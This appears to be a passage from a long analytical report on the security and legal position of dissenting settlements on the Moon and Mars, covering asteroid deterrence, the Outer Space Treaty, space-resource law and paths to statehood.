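Bowen calls the idea of launching sneak attacks on satellites from around the Moon "strategically absurd", because the defenders would have days to respond. He also sees no use for the Moon in wars on Earth. He accepts that it could become worth fighting over if it proved economically valuable, but does not expect that in the foreseeable future. Being of no military interest might protect early settlers better than any weapon they could build.

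A settlement would not stay safe for long just because a power on Earth lacked dedicated space weapons, since any spacecraft that can steer precisely can also ram. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its half-tonne DART spacecraft at 6 kilometres per second into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across and 11 million kilometres from Earth. A lunar habitat could be a similar size and would be much closer.

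### Could settlers deter an attack?

Settlers who could not stop an attack might still make it too costly. Roughly speaking, a power that weighs its own losses would hold back if

chance that settlers can hit back × damage they would do > what the power gains by attacking

A settlement could threaten the power's satellites, its mines on other worlds or the stations that refuel its ships. These are expensive and fragile, and could be destroyed without killing anyone. *An Inflection Point for Space*, a review of Deudney's book in Issues in Science and Technology, says that he gives too little credit to nuclear deterrence, which it calls precarious but exceptionally powerful when it works.

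Nuclear powers deter one another partly by hiding missiles in submarines, so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them all. A young settlement with three known sites could not count on any of its weapons surviving such an attack. Threatening cities on Earth would be even less convincing, because most of the victims would be the ruler's subjects, whom an automated state no longer needs, and some might be the settlers' own relatives.

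### Turning asteroids into weapons

DART, a test of how to protect Earth from asteroids, slightly shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro had warned in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that the technology for diverting asteroids was more dangerous than the asteroids. The same technology could put a harmless asteroid on a collision course with Earth.

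Plenty of asteroids would be available. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so for every asteroid on course to hit Earth, roughly 60<sup>2</sup>, or 3,600, will pass within the Moon's distance and miss. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* reports Sagan's estimate that the chance of needing to deflect an asteroid in any 50-year period is about one in 10,000. He thought misuse of deflection technology was almost certainly more likely than that, but this was a judgement about people, which nobody can measure.

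Deudney warns that asteroid deflection could produce "the most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever devised". An asteroid the size of Dimorphos, hitting Earth at 20 kilometres per second, would release about 200 megatons, four times the largest nuclear test. He wants the spacefaring states to develop the technology together and agree that none will build it alone. McKenna doubts that such an agreement could prevent cheating. Settlers who moved asteroids to mine them would own much of the equipment needed for such a weapon.

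But an asteroid makes a slow weapon. For a push along its orbit,

distance shifted ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

To make an asteroid hit Earth when it would otherwise pass at the Moon's distance, settlers acting ten years ahead would have to change its speed by about 0.4 metres per second. DART changed Dimorphos's speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. If the power noticed with five years left, it would only have to shift the asteroid by Earth's radius, which would take about a thirtieth of the settlers' speed change. Aiming would also be difficult. Earth moves its own width along its orbit in seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrived ten minutes late would miss.

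Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* makes a similar case against Sagan's fear, arguing that such weapons are slow, usable only once and hard to conceal, and that the target could deflect the asteroid again. Ord considers such an attack extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact.

The delay is a serious flaw for deterrence. Settlers could not begin a ten-year retaliation after their settlement was destroyed, so they would have to prepare the asteroid beforehand and keep it on a near-miss course, ready for a final push. From Earth, this would look much like an attack in progress, and the safest response might be to destroy the settlement at once. Even a natural impact could be mistaken for an attack. *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, in the London Review of Books, suggests that the 1908 impact that flattened some 2,000 square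 kilometres of Siberian forest might have started a nuclear war if it had come fifty years later.

### If only one side had superhuman AI

A power with AI far more capable than any human strategist would overcome several of the handicaps described so far. It could occupy settlements with robots, which need no food or return trip. If the AI also sped up the power's industry, the power could build much larger lasers. With a mirror a kilometre wide, a laser's spot on Mars would shrink from 13 kilometres to about 130 metres. The power might not need lasers at all if it could find a flaw in the software that ran the settlers' air supply.

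Warning time would also be less useful to settlers without such an AI. Two months is long enough for a fast designer with an automated workshop to invent and build a defence, but ordinary engineers might only manage to move everyone underground. If the settlers had an equally capable AI, distance would protect them better, because they could build defences locally while the power had to ship its weapons across space. The power's far larger industry could still overwhelm them.

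Superhuman AI would also alarm the power, because even a small settlement that had it and a supply of asteroids could grow into a serious military threat. Nobody on Earth could be sure what the settlement was building, which would give the power a reason to strike while the settlement was still weak. This is conjecture, since no such AI has fought a war, but it suggests that settlers would be most at risk just as they were becoming able to defend themselves.

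### Bombardment or embargo?

Dolman predicts that governments on Earth will try harder to control settlers as they grow more independent, and that the settlers will resent it. If a settlement still needs deliveries, a power on Earth is more likely to impose an embargo than to bomb it. An embargo costs the power almost nothing, leaves the buildings and machines intact, and can end as soon as the settlers give in. Bombing would destroy things the power might want, and might provoke retaliation or turn people on Earth against the power.

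Once a settlement had become self-sufficient, the power might leave it alone, or use limited force to make an embargo work again. A few accurate hits on the radiators, the power plant or the only chip factory would leave most of the settlers alive but dependent on replacements from Earth. A power would have reason to bombard the settlement heavily mainly if it wanted to destroy it, most likely because it feared what the settlers could build or throw at Earth. Settlers could make both kinds of attack less tempting by keeping duplicates of vital equipment far apart and underground, and by staying away from asteroids that pass near Earth.

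## What does space law let settlers claim and own?

Settlers would face space law before they faced any attack, because they would need a government's permission to launch. Most of that law comes from the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, including every state that launches people. Its negotiators were mainly worried about Cold War governments and wrote no article on settlement, so lawyers have to infer settlers' rights from rules written for other purposes.

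### The treaty, article by article

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets all states explore and use outer space freely, with free access to every part of celestial bodies such as the Moon, Mars and asteroids. No government may close Mars to other states. But this freedom belongs to states, and private settlers share in it only through a state.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, the rule of non-appropriation, forbids "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. A state that governed unclaimed land on Earth for long enough usually came to own it, but governing a city on Mars for a century would give a state no title to the ground.

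Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and celestial bodies. It also forbids military bases, fortifications and weapons tests on celestial bodies. Settlers on Mars could bury their homes to block radiation but could not lawfully build a missile battery beside them. The ban on bases does not cover free-floating habitats.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their private groups do in space, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State". The treaty sets no date or distance at which this supervision ends.

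Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel in space or on another world. The article also preserves ownership of spacecraft and of objects built on another world.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens all stations on celestial bodies to representatives of other member states after reasonable notice. A settlement on Mars could delay a dominant power's inspectors for safety reasons but could not lawfully refuse them permanently. Because access is reciprocal, the settlers' government could demand to see the power's bases too.

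### One settlement, two governments

Suppose a private group forms a company in country B, launches from country A in a ship registered in B, and builds a settlement on Mars. Two later treaties, on liability (1972) and registration (1975), add some details.

| Question | Source of the rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must supervise the group? | Article VI | B, though A will also want to license the launch |
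| Who pays if the ship falls on a town in another country? | Article VII, Liability Convention | A and B, even if nobody was at fault |
| Who pays if it damages another country's base on Mars? | The same | A and B, but only if they or their people were at fault |
| Whose law applies inside the landed ship? | Article VIII | B's |
| Whose law applies in a dome made of Martian soil? | Unclear | Probably B's, at least for B's citizens |
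| What may the group own? | Article VIII and B's own laws | The ship, equipment and buildings, and perhaps the ice and metal it extracts |
| What may it not own? | Article II | The ground |

The group could not choose B as freely as a shipowner chooses a country of registration. Only a launching state may register a spacecraft. A launching state is one that launches the spacecraft, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. To qualify, B would have to treat the company's purchase of a launch as B's own, which some governments do and others resist. A and B would also have to agree on which of them registers the spacecraft.

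If the company came from a third country, the treaty would not make clear which state was the "appropriate" one to supervise it. Several states might claim that right or try to avoid the duty.

The dome is a problem because Article VIII gives B jurisdiction over launched objects, and nobody launched the dome. It is also unclear whether a child born in it counts as the ship's "personnel". The International Space Station partners avoided similar problems by agreeing that each would have jurisdiction over the modules it registered and over its own citizens. Settlers' governments could make a similar agreement, but as a settlement grew out of local material over generations, a smaller and smaller share of it would have come from B.

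For people fleeing a dominant power, the country that registers their ship matters more than the launch site. If the dominant power registers it, Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty keeps them under that power's law. If an independent rival registers it, the same article gives the rival's government a legal reason to object when somebody interferes with the ship.

### Could a private owner claim the land instead?

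Article II forbids only "national" appropriation, so some writers conclude that private people may still own land. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, argues that a purely private settlement avoids this ban because it does not extend any state's sovereignty. He adds that "supervision is not jurisdiction", so a state's duty to supervise the settlement under Article VI need not put it under that state's rule.

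He is right about Article VI, but Article VIII gives the registering state jurisdiction over the settlers' craft. Most space lawyers also reject his reading of Article II. *Sorry, Elon* (2020), Cristian van Eijk's article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, reports broad academic agreement that Article II's ban covers private claims, because private groups act in space with a state's authorisation.

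A title to land is of little use unless a court will order trespassers off the land. If an American court did that for a valley on Mars, the United States would be governing the valley, which Article II forbids. Gregory Nemitz, an American, tested this after announcing in 2000 that he owned the asteroid Eros. When a NASA probe landed there in 2001, he billed the agency $20 for parking. NASA refused to pay, and American courts dismissed his lawsuit.

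Salter's main example would avoid this difficulty because it involves no land. In 1996 Spencer MacCallum, who studied voluntary communities, drafted a lease for an imaginary orbital settlement called ORBIS. A company would own the whole structure, lease sites in it permanently, and promise never to tax the residents. Article VIII allows this ownership because the habitat's floor is a manufactured object. Article XII would not apply to the habitat, since it opens only stations on celestial bodies to other states' representatives. On paper, the treaty restricts free-floating habitats least, but their builders would still need raw material from the Moon or the asteroids.

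### From land to ice and metal

Whether settlers may own what they dig up is the most disputed question in this area. In 2015 the United States passed a law that entitles its citizens to possess, use and sell space resources they obtain. The law also disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed a law in 2017 that lets companies based there own space resources if they get a government licence. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws of their own.

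Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though no state owns the ocean. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept the lunar samples they brought home, and in 1993 Sotheby's sold some of the Soviet material for $442,500.

Critics reply that Article II bars national appropriation "by means of use". They also say fishing is a poor comparison, because fish breed and move about, whereas a miner who removes all the ice from a crater has used up part of the Moon. Keeping a few grams for research, they add, is a weak precedent for selling ice by the tonne. But Article I expressly allows use, and settlers could hardly live on Mars without using its water. It is less clear whether they could sell that water, or take so much that nobody else can use the site.

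The United States has gathered support for its position through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space that it launched with seven other countries in 2020. Shaw (2026), in *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, counts 78 signatories. China and Russia have not signed. The signatories share the interpretation that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) notes that the Accords are non-binding even for signatories and do not amend the treaty.

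The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes nearly the opposite approach. It covers every celestial body in the solar system except Earth. It makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", bars anyone from owning resources still in the ground, and calls on its members to set up an international system to manage mining once it becomes feasible. Völkerrechtsblog counted 18 member states in 2020, and Saudi Arabia has since left. None of the three states that launch people ever joined, so the agreement would affect settlers mainly if their sponsor were a member.

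A United Nations working group is trying to agree on principles for the use of space resources. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), its July 2025 draft, puts the many disputed passages in square brackets. The draft would keep all areas open to all states and make governments review private mining before it starts. One member proposed a special international body to check compliance. Bracketed wording would exclude sunlight from the definition of "space resources", which could matter if a power set out to collect much of the Sun's output.

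The draft also left open the main dispute, which is whether extracting resources counts as appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a pro-settlement organisation's comment on a later draft, quotes a possible extra principle that extraction "does not inherently constitute" appropriation. That is the position of the Accords, but the members had not agreed on it in October 2025.

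In April 2026 the chair told delegates that the working group hoped for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The General Assembly might then adopt the principles, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page by the UN's space office, UNOOSA. Such a resolution would not be binding, but governments might copy the principles into the licences they issue.

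### How to hold a site without claiming it

A few ridges near the Moon's south pole get sunlight for most of the year and are close to craters that hold ice. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues estimated that the best-lit peaks cover only about one square kilometre. They imagined putting a solar telescope on one of these peaks. Others would have to stay off the peak to avoid disturbing the telescope, so its owner would control the place without claiming it.

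A settlement or a mine could do the same in several lawful steps. The first arrival lands equipment, which it still owns under Article VIII. Article IX requires later arrivals to show "due regard" for its activities and to consult before doing anything likely to interfere harmfully with them. The first arrival then announces a safety zone, which under the Accords is an area where others should notify it and coordinate their plans. Meanwhile it extracts the ice, which its own government treats as the first arrival's property.

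A small installation can affect a large area. Rocket exhaust throws lunar dust long distances, and in 2011 NASA advised visitors to land at least two kilometres from the Apollo sites. For a keep-out distance *r*,

area affected = π × *r*<sup>2</sup>

A circle with a two-kilometre radius covers about 12.6 square kilometres. An ice plant ten metres across covers about 79 square metres, so it could discourage landings on 160,000 times as much ground as it occupies.

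The Accords limit this tactic. Signatories agree that a zone should be no larger than the work requires and should end when the work does, and that everyone keeps the right of free access. A later arrival could enter the zone or land further away. But an operator with continuous work could keep a zone going for decades, and a cautious newcomer might go elsewhere to avoid an accident and having to pay for it.

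The tactic would work far better at a rare site than across a planet. The surface of Mars is about 145 million square kilometres, so covering it would take more than 11 million zones of this size. Settlers shut out of one good valley could look for another, unless the dominant power had enough machines to occupy the other valleys too.

NASA may be an early user of such a site, since Salter reports that it plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the lunar south pole. The Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns that whoever arrives first could set the rules for everyone else, and calls for agreement before anyone draws a perimeter. Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reports that some researchers go further and call for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon, because they fear irreversible damage to its environment.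 A moratorium could deny a dominant power its head start, but without an exception for life support, it would also stop dissenters from mining the ice they needed to live.

### Is Mars a "free planet"?

The terms of service that SpaceX published for its Starlink internet service in October 2020 put services on Earth and the Moon under California law. For services on Mars, or on the way there, customers had to recognise Mars as "a free planet" and accept that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". Settlers would resolve disputes through "self-governing principles", to be established in good faith at the time of settlement. *One Small Click for Man*, a post by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, describes a later version that applies Texas law on the Moon and keeps the Mars clause.

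The clause is half right. Under Article II, no government has sovereignty over Martian territory, so Ground Based Space Matters' *Is Mars a “Free Planet,” and May No Country Authorize Martian Activities?* concludes that Mars "probably is" a free planet. But governments do have authority over their own companies and registered ships, wherever those go. Likewise, a sailor on the high seas is outside every country's territory but still subject to the law of the state whose flag the ship flies.

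Lawyers who reject the clause give different reasons. Salmeri (2020), in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says*, considers it void because a contract between a company and its customers cannot cancel the obligations of the United States. He also thinks it clearly conflicts with Article VIII. Phaup agrees that the treaty overrides the clause and notes that the United States would be both SpaceX's launch state and its state of registry. Völkerrechtsblog relies on Article II instead, since Article VIII concerns jurisdiction over objects. In that view, a company that tries to establish the only law on Mars is claiming sovereignty, and the United States would have to answer for that claim.

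Such a claim could even benefit the United States. In 1928 an arbitrator awarded the island of Palmas, in what is now Indonesia, to the Netherlands, partly because of what the Dutch East India Company had done there. If Article II ever weakened, other states might see SpaceX's free planet as an American colony.

Bleddyn Bowen, the critic of the high-ground theory of space, told Inverse that the clause made him laugh and that its language violates the treaty. Salmeri takes it more seriously because SpaceX also intends to carry the passengers. They would depend on the company for air, food and a way home, so he doubts that they and SpaceX could negotiate any principles in good faith. He accepts that a large Martian community could eventually claim self-government, but thinks it would need international law to do it.

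### Whom does non-appropriation protect?

Article II gives useful legal protection to dissenters who arrive late. A dominant power that landed first could not lawfully annex Mars, sell it off or treat everyone who came later as a trespasser. Paper grants like Humphrey Gilbert's in America would have no legal effect on Mars, and any state that wanted to help the dissenters would have good grounds for ignoring such grants.

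The same article works against dissenters who have already settled. Suppose a hundred of them live beside the only good ice deposit in a region, and the power lands a thousand robots around them. The settlers own their buildings but not the surrounding land. Article I lets the power go anywhere, so they cannot order the robots to leave, and Article IV forbids them to fortify the site. They could complain if the robots interfered with their work, but the power could plausibly answer that it was only using Mars, as the treaty allows.

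While several strong states exist, dissenters probably gain more than they lose from the rule against claiming territory in space. They would be unlikely to win a race for territory, and the rule removes the reason for one. Once one power is dominant, the rule helps them less, because that power could control a planet through numbers and machinery without holding title. A recognised border would at least make an intrusion easy to identify. Whether settlers could ever have one depends partly on whether they could become a state.

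### What if the enforcer is the dominant power?

The treaty created no court or police force. States enforce it by protesting, negotiating and threatening to respond in kind. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without accepting liability. The Soviet Union had little to gain from a long quarrel with Canada, and other countries' accidents could harm its own satellites.

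A dominant power would have no equal to respond in kind. It could also lawfully withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. Only states can bring claims under the Liability Convention, so settlers would need a state to act for them, and every state willing to do so might be under the power's control.

A dominant power would probably find it more useful to keep the Outer Space Treaty than to abandon it. Under Article VI, it could demand that a weaker country revoke the settlers' licence for lack of proper supervision. Article XII would give its inspectors a reason to enter the settlement, and Article IV would give them a reason to look for weapons. Meanwhile, the power would authorise and supervise its own machines. If it handed the enforcement of its laws to an AI, as in MacAskill's example of a permanent constitution, Article II might restrain the power for a very long time, but the settlers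 would remain under Article VI supervision for just as long.

A strong state can also choose the interpretation that suits it. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed the solar system "the province of all humans" and open to a permanent presence by American citizens, consistent with American law and the country's international obligations. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*, notes that the proclamation provides no direction or funding. She quotes Scott Pace, a former White House space official, who says the "province" phrase fits the treaty but does not make space a global commons in law. Völkerrechtsblog, by contrast, argues that Mars belongs to everyone in common under Article II. No court has decided between these interpretations.

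Settlers would get the most from the treaty by using it early. They could register their ship with a government outside the power's control and get that government's written recognition of their right to the ice they mine. They could also publish the location of their site before anyone else arrived. These steps would not stop a power that had decided to ignore the law, but they would give other states a documented breach to hold against it while it still needed their cooperation.

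## Could a settlement become a recognised state?

Settlers who wanted a border that others had to respect would probably need their own state, because under international law, territory belongs to states, not to companies or communities. The usual test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention, which the United States and its Latin American neighbours signed in 1933. The test requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The Space Review's *The legal aspects of outer space settlers and settlements* describes these criteria as widely accepted customary law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty. None of the criteria requires a state to be on Earth, though nobody in 1933 would have thought to include that requirement.

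### Population, government and foreign relations

The law sets no minimum population for a state. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and a seat at the United Nations, so a settlement would not need the million people that Zhu and Haqq-Misra treat as typical of sovereign territories. But the people must live there permanently. The few thousand people who work in Antarctica each summer don't meet this requirement because they go home afterwards, and rotating crews at a mining base wouldn't meet it either. A town where people raised children and grew old would.

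Asgardia shows that a list of members does little to make a project a state. A Russian businessman proclaimed it a nation in space in 2016, and hundreds of thousands of people signed up online. All of them lived on Earth, and the only thing Asgardia had in space was a satellite the size of a loaf of bread, which burned up in 2022.

To become a state, a settlement would need a government that runs it independently. Manchukuo, which Japan set up in north-east China in 1932, had its own head of state and ministries, but most countries regarded it as a puppet. They could take the same view of a settlement whose officials took orders from a company on Earth, or whose air plant needed a password from Earth to keep working. In *States in Space?*, the space lawyer von der Dunk (2023) doubts that any private corporation, however rich, could do a state's job. A company town would therefore need a public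 government before it could claim independence.

The capacity for foreign relations means being free to make agreements with other states and able to keep them. A settlement could negotiate by radio, and a delay of several minutes would hardly matter. The settlement would fail this test if a sponsoring government still decided its foreign policy.

### Territory on a world nobody may claim

Territory is the hardest criterion for a Mars settlement to meet. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating any part of Mars, so it is hard to see how a new nation could have territory there. The settlement's size would not matter, since Vatican City covers only about half a square kilometre. Its borders would not have to be final either, since the United Nations admitted Israel in 1949 while Israel's borders were still in dispute.

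Von der Dunk proposes reading Article II as binding only states on Earth, because its purpose was to stop those states from racing one another for colonies. A state whose land, people and government were all on Mars would not be anybody's colony, and agreed borders between neighbouring settlements might prevent conflict. He accepts that this could require an amendment, or at least an agreed reinterpretation, because the article makes no such exception.

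The exception would also be easy to abuse. A dominant power could send loyal settlers to Mars, declare them independent and recognise their claim to half the planet.

In *The Political Sovereignty of a Colony in Outer Space*, Lavigne proposes giving Mars two legal statuses at once. For states on Earth, it would remain common to all, but an independent people living there could claim it. Lavigne excludes the Moon as too close to Earth's gravitational field. But Earth's gravity has no edge, so any cut-off would be a political choice. Lavigne calls the scheme a "legal fiction", and no court has adopted it.

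A free-floating habitat would need no land, but a court might not accept a manufactured structure as territory. In 1967 a former British army major occupied an abandoned gun platform in the North Sea and named it the Principality of Sealand. A court in Cologne ruled in 1978 that the platform was not territory, because a state needs a natural part of Earth's surface. Read literally, the ruling would also exclude Mars. It does not bind other countries' courts, but few judges have considered the question.

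Settlers could also claim limited rights instead of full ownership. Haqq-Misra (2025), in *Sovereignty on Mars*, suggests borrowing from the law of the sea, under which a coastal state has special rights to fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, although foreign ships may pass through. Around a single settlement on Mars, a zone with that radius would cover

π × (370 km)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 430,000 square kilometres

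Each zone would cover about 0.3% of the planet's surface. That is a lot of land for a village, and fewer than 350 such zones would equal the whole surface in area. Haqq-Misra thinks the zones could arise through local agreements and common practice, as much of the law of the sea did. Settlers would still need their neighbours to respect the zones.

### Does a state exist before others recognise it?

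Lawyers disagree about what recognition does. Under the declaratory theory, which is reflected in the Montevideo Convention, a community becomes a state by meeting the criteria for statehood, and recognition only acknowledges this. Under the constitutive theory, a community becomes a state through recognition by other states.

The theories lead to different conclusions in two cases on Earth. Somaliland has governed itself since breaking away from Somalia in 1991, but almost no states recognise it. More than 150 states recognise Palestine, although its government does not control most of the territory it claims. Von der Dunk prefers to judge statehood by the facts, partly because nobody can say how many recognitions would be enough. Unlike the convention, he treats the capacity for foreign relations as part of the constitutive theory, since states usually express that capacity through recognition.

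If a settlement met all four criteria but a dominant power refused to recognise it, it would still be a state under the declaratory theory. Attacking it would therefore break the United Nations Charter's ban on force between states, and any other government could lawfully sign treaties with it. Under the constitutive theory, it would have these rights only in its dealings with states that recognised it, and would have none if the dominant power persuaded every other state to refuse.

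A settlement that counted as a state under the declaratory theory would still have to be admitted to the United Nations. Admission requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and a recommendation from the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Somaliland's foreign minister made a declaratory argument in October 2026, while still seeking recognition. According to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026), he said that Somaliland's sovereignty is a reality Somalia cannot alter.

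### Are settlers a people?

The United Nations declared in 1960 that "all peoples have the right to self-determination". Under a second resolution, passed the next day, this right mainly concerned territories that were geographically separate from the country that ran them, ethnically or culturally distinct from it, and subordinate to it. Lawyers call the requirement of geographic separation the salt-water test because it picked out overseas colonies.

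A settlement on Mars would easily pass a test of geographical separation. Its founding generation might not be culturally distinct, though, since most would have grown up in the countries that sent them. Dissenters from many countries would share a cause, but the law gives the right to self-determination to peoples, not political movements. Their grandchildren would have a better claim to be a people, but the dissenters would need independence most in the founding generation.

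The Falkland Islands are a rare comparison because settlers there did not displace an indigenous population. In 2013 all but three of about 1,500 voters chose to remain a British territory. Britain says this settles the matter. Argentina replies that Britain took the islands from it in 1833 and then planted the population there, so the islanders are not a people with a right to decide. No country could say that a Mars settlement had taken its land, but a sponsoring country could still say that the settlers were simply its own citizens living far away.

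Outside decolonisation, governments resist any right to secede because it would let groups break up existing countries. Lavigne argues that this objection does not apply in space, because no state can have territory on Mars and so none would lose any if settlers there became independent. A government that ruled those settlers without title might also count as an occupier, and a 1970 resolution extended self-determination to peoples under foreign domination.

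This is the settlers' best legal argument, but their sponsor would still have reasons to object. It would lose citizens, expensive equipment and its jurisdiction under Article VIII. It might also say that its constitution forbids secession, as Spain did when Catalonia held an independence vote in 2017.

Some lawyers also believe in remedial secession, a right to leave a state that seriously abuses a people and shuts them out of government. Such a right would suit dissenters, but its legal basis is weak. Canada's Supreme Court mentioned the idea in a 1998 ruling on Quebec. Lavigne says the court put it on the same legal footing as colonisation and occupation, but the judges left open whether international law recognises it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law, but it did not say that Kosovo had a right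 to secede.

A right to self-determination may not bring independence either. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and the territory became independent only in 2002, although the United Nations had never accepted the annexation. The International Court of Justice supported self-determination for Western Sahara in 1975, but Morocco now controls about 80% of the territory. Lavigne concludes that a people in space would largely have to achieve independence in practice before the law recognised it.

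### Would a new state have to obey the Outer Space Treaty?

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Lavigne and The Space Review argue that a newly independent Mars could claim territory because it would never have signed the Outer Space Treaty. The Space Review adds that Mars could then offer to join the treaty if others recognised its claims. But Article II would apply to Mars once it joined, so the deal would also have to protect the land it already held.

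The argument is circular as well. Settlers need territory to become a state, but Article II stops applying to them only once they are a state. Until then they are citizens of countries that have joined the treaty, and those countries must supervise them under Article VI. To escape the circle, settlers would have to argue that statehood can arise from a situation that was unlawful at the start. The Boers offer some support for this. British law did not allow them to renounce the Crown, but they founded republics that Britain later recognised.

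A new state may also inherit treaties from an old one. Under a 1978 convention, former colonies need not keep those treaties, but other breakaway states generally remain bound by the treaties of the country they left. Under that rule, settlers would gain from presenting themselves as a colonised people rather than as secessionists. But only about two dozen states have joined the convention, and its rules are written for land that once belonged to the parent state, which could not be true of land on Mars.

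Customary law is a more serious obstacle. New states must generally obey existing custom, regardless of which treaties they have signed. According to Haqq-Misra, some legal scholars, but not all, think the Outer Space Treaty has become custom. The evidence in favour is that most states have joined the treaty and no government has annexed part of the Moon. But most of those governments had promised by treaty not to, so their restraint is weak evidence that the rule binds anyone else. Most of the roughly 75 United Nations members outside the treaty have never been able to claim anything in space. A group of equatorial countries did claim the stretches of high orbit above them in 1976, but other states rejected the claim.

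If non-appropriation is customary international law, whether it would bind a Martian state depends on whom it covers. It would if it forbids all states to claim land in space, but not if it only forbids states on Earth to expand into space, as von der Dunk reads it.

Other governments could also have a duty not to recognise the settlement. States must not recognise a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty can override it. The ban on conquest is the standard example. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council told all states not to recognise the annexation. Few lawyers consider non-appropriation a peremptory norm, so the duty would probably not apply to a peaceful settlement.

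But a government that recognised a settlement founded by its own citizens could still be accused of appropriating land through them. Two governments could even agree to recognise each other's settlements. A dominant power could make this accusation against any country that helped the dissenters, and ignore it when recognising its own settlements.

### Agreeing on independence in advance

Several writers want to decide the question before anyone lives on Mars. The Strategy Bridge's *A Case for Martian Independence* proposes independence from the first landing, so that countries on Earth would have no colonies there to fight over. It does not explain who would have the authority to declare independence. A few dozen people who depended on supplies from Earth would also struggle to act independently, whatever their legal status.

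Haqq-Misra has worked out a fuller plan to free Mars from Earth's control, with five rules:

- Everyone is a citizen of either Earth or Mars, but never both.
- People can gain money and power only on their home planet.
- People from Earth may do science on Mars only if the Martians agree.
- Only Martians decide how to use Martian land.
- People on Earth may give Martians gifts but may not make demands.

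These rules would be close to ideal for dissenters once the settlement could support itself. Until then, the ban on profit would remove most commercial reasons to send them spare parts, and they would have to live on gifts. Giving Martians sole control of the land also conflicts with the free access that Article I guarantees. Haqq-Misra calls the plan idealistic. His working assumptions are that spacefaring states will not hand their powers to a world space agency, share their profits or all join a new space treaty. It is hard to see how the five rules could bind anybody without such a treaty.

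In their paper on referendums, Zhu and Haqq-Misra make the more modest proposal of agreeing beforehand on the conditions under which a vote for independence would count. They prefer Canada's approach to Spain's. Quebec's voters rejected independence by just over one percentage point in 1995, and Canada then passed a law on how it would treat a future vote. Zhu and Haqq-Misra say that this law requires 50% plus one vote, but that figure comes from a law Quebec passed in response. The Canadian law asks for a "clear majority" and lets the federal parliament decide after the vote whether there was one, so settlers would be wise to seek a written agreement that states the required majority.

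They would also need to agree on who could vote. In a town of 5,000, a few shiploads of loyal newcomers could change the result. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, limited its independence referendums mainly to long-term residents for this reason.

Zhu and Haqq-Misra also suggest handing over powers in stages. For example, a settlement might gain the right to adjust its own taxes after its oxygen system had worked reliably for ten years. Greenland has also gained autonomy in stages. It gained home rule from Denmark in 1979 and left the European Economic Community in 1985, although Denmark stayed. A 2009 law allows Greenland to become fully independent, which requires a referendum there and the consent of the Danish parliament.

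Staged autonomy depends on the supervising state's good faith. That state could delay the handover by repeatedly finding faults in the oxygen system, so someone else should judge the tests. Lavigne also warns that a state that kept control of a settlement's defence and foreign policy might in effect be extending its sovereignty to Mars. If a dominant power took over the supervising state partway through the process, it would gain all the authority not yet handed over.

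### What life without recognition costs

A de facto state governs itself but has recognition from few or no other states. Several have lasted for decades.

| De facto state | Recognised by | What it has lacked | What has sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somaliland, since 1991 | Israel | Membership of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, and so their loans | Livestock exports, a port, money from emigrants |
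| Taiwan | About a dozen states | A seat at the United Nations | Advanced industry, American arms |
| Northern Cyprus, since 1983 | Turkey | Direct flights from anywhere but Turkey; easy access to European markets | Turkish money and troops |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 1991–2023 | No United Nations member | Any state with a clear legal right to defend it | Armenian support, by a single road |

Taiwan is rich because others want what it makes, especially computer chips, and trade with it whether or not they recognise it. A settlement with something valuable to sell might do as well. But an unrecognised state can have trouble getting its paperwork accepted. In 1994 the European Union's court ruled that member states could not accept export certificates from Northern Cyprus's authorities, which made it much harder for the territory to sell its fruit and potatoes in the EU. A Mars settlement could have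 similar trouble with ship registrations, patents and insurance.

The most worrying precedent for an outpost that depends on outside supplies is Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that international law treated as part of Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan blocked the road to Armenia in December 2022, and food and medicine ran short. It attacked in September 2023 and won within a day. Almost all of the region's people, more than 100,000, fled. Recognition might not have saved them, since Ukraine was a recognised state and Russia still invaded it. But recognition did let other governments openly arm Ukraine as a fellow state, which nobody did for Nagorno-Karabakh.

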